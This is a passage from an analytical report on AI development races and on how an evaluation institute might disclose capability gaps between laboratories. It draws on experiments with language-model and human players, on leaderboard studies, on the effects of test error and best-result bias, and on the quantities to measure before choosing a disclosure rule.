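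In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) ran the same race with language models as players. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56 per cent of the time. The seven models ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with 60 player records for each model.

The team also ran races with three to five players and told some models how willing they were to take risks. The table shows how often GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices in each position.

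| Instruction about risk | Leader | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| Cautious | 6% | 15% | 12% |
| Moderate | 41% | 38% | 33% |
| Risk-seeking | 63% | 54% | 50% |

Without an instruction, the model took more risks when it was behind, but with a risk-seeking instruction it took more when it was ahead. Pham and colleagues suspect this reversal happened because unsafe choices move a player forward, so reckless players are more likely to end up in the lead. The human data have the same problem, since nobody assigned positions at random. GPT-5.4-nano, without an instruction, chose the unsafe option between 84 and 87 per cent of the time in every position.

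These results are weak evidence of how a company would behave. Among the models that the team tested with a full range of risk instructions, switching from the most cautious instruction to the most risk-seeking one raised unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. In a separate comprehension test, the small model Qwen2.5-7B recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. The models also saw the full state of the race before each move, so this study did not vary information either.

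### Experiments that changed what players knew

Two experiments outside AI did vary information and found opposite results. In *Public Leaderboard Feedback in Sampling Competition* (Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha, 2022), 96 students competed in pairs for a $10 prize. In each of ten periods, a student could pay $1 to draw a random score, and the highest score won. The students saw only their own scores in eight contests and also saw the leading score in eight others.

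The pairs bought an average of 8.50 draws when scores were private and 7.54 when the leading score was visible. Theory had predicted a larger drop, from 8.36 to 6.34. Followers drew more often than leaders, but less often as the leading score rose. In the last period, followers who could see the leading score drew 63 per cent of the time when it was 15 or less and 39 per cent when it was higher, compared with a predicted 21 per cent for the higher scores. Distant followers cut back, as the race models assume, but many kept going longer than they should have.

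In *Dynamic Tournament Design*, Lemus and Marshall (2020) found that a public leaderboard raised effort. They randomly assigned 44 online prediction contests to show a live leaderboard or not. Each contest had five students, lasted ten days and offered a $50 prize. Contests with a leaderboard received about 39 submissions on average, compared with about 8 for those without, and the best score was also higher with a leaderboard.

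According to one study, a leaderboard discourages players who see they are far behind but shows others that they must work harder to stay competitive. The study's model of 57 larger contests suggests that leaderboards raise participation more when the lead changes often and each attempt is expensive relative to the prize. In frontier AI, attempts are expensive and several companies take turns in the lead, so on this evidence publishing results could well increase effort.

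Effort is not the same as cutting safety, though, and neither experiment let players choose how safe to be. No published experiment appears to offer that choice while also varying what rivals know about each other. Researchers could run the AI race again and randomly assign pairs to see the exact gap between them, a broad category or nothing. In the original experiment, the group with the lowest maximum risk differed from the other two by about a third of a standard deviation. Detecting a difference of that size with 80 per cent probability would take about 145 independent players per condition, and more in practice because paired players influence each other.

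An institute can test the rule by assuming that a fraction z of followers race out of desperation after hearing either "far" or "no clear contest". With a prior of 0.6, full disclosure then leads to racing in 60 + 40z per cent of tests, and the two-message rule in 33 + 67z per cent. If z is one quarter, the figures are 70 and 50 per cent. The two-message rule leads to less racing unless every follower is desperate. If the prior is 0.3 and silence keeps the follower calm, publishing the truth with the same z leads to racing 47.5 per cent of the time, up from 30 per cent with no desperate followers, which strengthens the case for silence.

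### When the test is wrong

So far, we have assumed the institute knows the true gap. A real test can report a far gap as close (a false "close") or a close gap as far (a false "far"). The next table gives each error a 10 per cent chance and assumes the follower knows the error rates.

| Test errors | Belief after "no clear contest", rule unchanged | Racing, rule unchanged | Racing, rule adjusted |
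|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 33% | 33% |
| False "close" only | 0.41 | 100% | 37% |
| False "far" only | 0.43 | 100% | 33% |
| Both | 0.44 | 100% | 38% |

If the institute ignores the errors, either kind pushes the follower over its threshold. If it allows for them, a false "far" does no harm, because the rule already reports some close cases as "no clear contest" and the institute can deliberately report fewer that way to compensate. A false "close" still does lasting damage, because it starts races when the true gap would have kept the follower from racing.

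Publishing raw test results to a calm follower carries a similar risk. With a prior of 0.3 and both error rates at 10 per cent, the result is "close" 34 per cent of the time, and the follower races each time. About one in five of those races is caused by a false alarm.

Errors of this size are plausible. If noise gives each score a standard deviation of 5 points, as assumed earlier, a gap that is really 10 points above the cut-off for "close" shows up as close about 8 per cent of the time. In Esposito and Zhang's model, halving validity raises this to 24 per cent. Running the test four times and averaging the scores halves the noise but doesn't remove bias. If the follower has gained 10 undeserved points by training on the test questions, the same gap shows up as close half the time, however often the institute repeats the test.

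Publishing only each laboratory's best result adds another bias. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates this practice in an AI market where published scores can rise but never fall. With the same noise, the best of five attempts scores on average 5.8 points higher than a single attempt. An institute that compares laboratories should therefore test each one equally often and report averages.

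Hiding the test questions reduces the incentive to train on them, but it isn't a complete remedy. In Dave and colleagues' simulation, keeping benchmarks private narrowed the gap between scores and users' satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. The simulated companies choose how much to invest in safety, but the study did not measure racing.

### What to measure before choosing a rule

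An institute can estimate, at least roughly, most of the quantities that decide between publishing, aggregating and withholding. It can ask a laboratory for a private forecast of the gap before each test, although a laboratory that wants fuller disclosure has a reason to exaggerate its worry. The institute can check the forecast against the laboratory's past behaviour. If a follower raced when the institute published nothing, for example, the follower's prior must have been above its threshold. *Data-Driven Persuasion* studies a designer who has data on past behaviour and chooses the rule that does best in the worst case.

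The table lists possible evidence for each quantity and how it should affect the choice.

| Quantity | Possible evidence | Which way it moves the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Prior that the gap is close | Private forecasts; reactions to past messages | Below the racing threshold, withhold; moderately above it, aggregate; near certainty, publish, because vagueness prevents few races |
| Racing threshold | Profit from an earlier release, set against the cost of a failed sprint | High: withhold or aggregate. Low: publish |
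| Decisiveness | Shifts in customers, revenue and investment after a small lead | High: withhold or aggregate. Low: publish |
| Whether racing breeds racing | Length of safety testing before and after a rival's release | Strongly: use a cautious category or private briefings. Not at all: publish a broad category |
| Other readers' gains | Decisions that defenders, buyers and legislators would change if they had the figure | Large: publish that figure. Small: withhold or aggregate |
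| Test error | Repeated runs; comparison with fresh questions | Large: add less deliberate vagueness, and repeat the test before reporting "close" |
| Outside information | Leaks, product launches and independent estimates of the gap | Plentiful: publish whether the gap is close or far. Scarce: aggregate |
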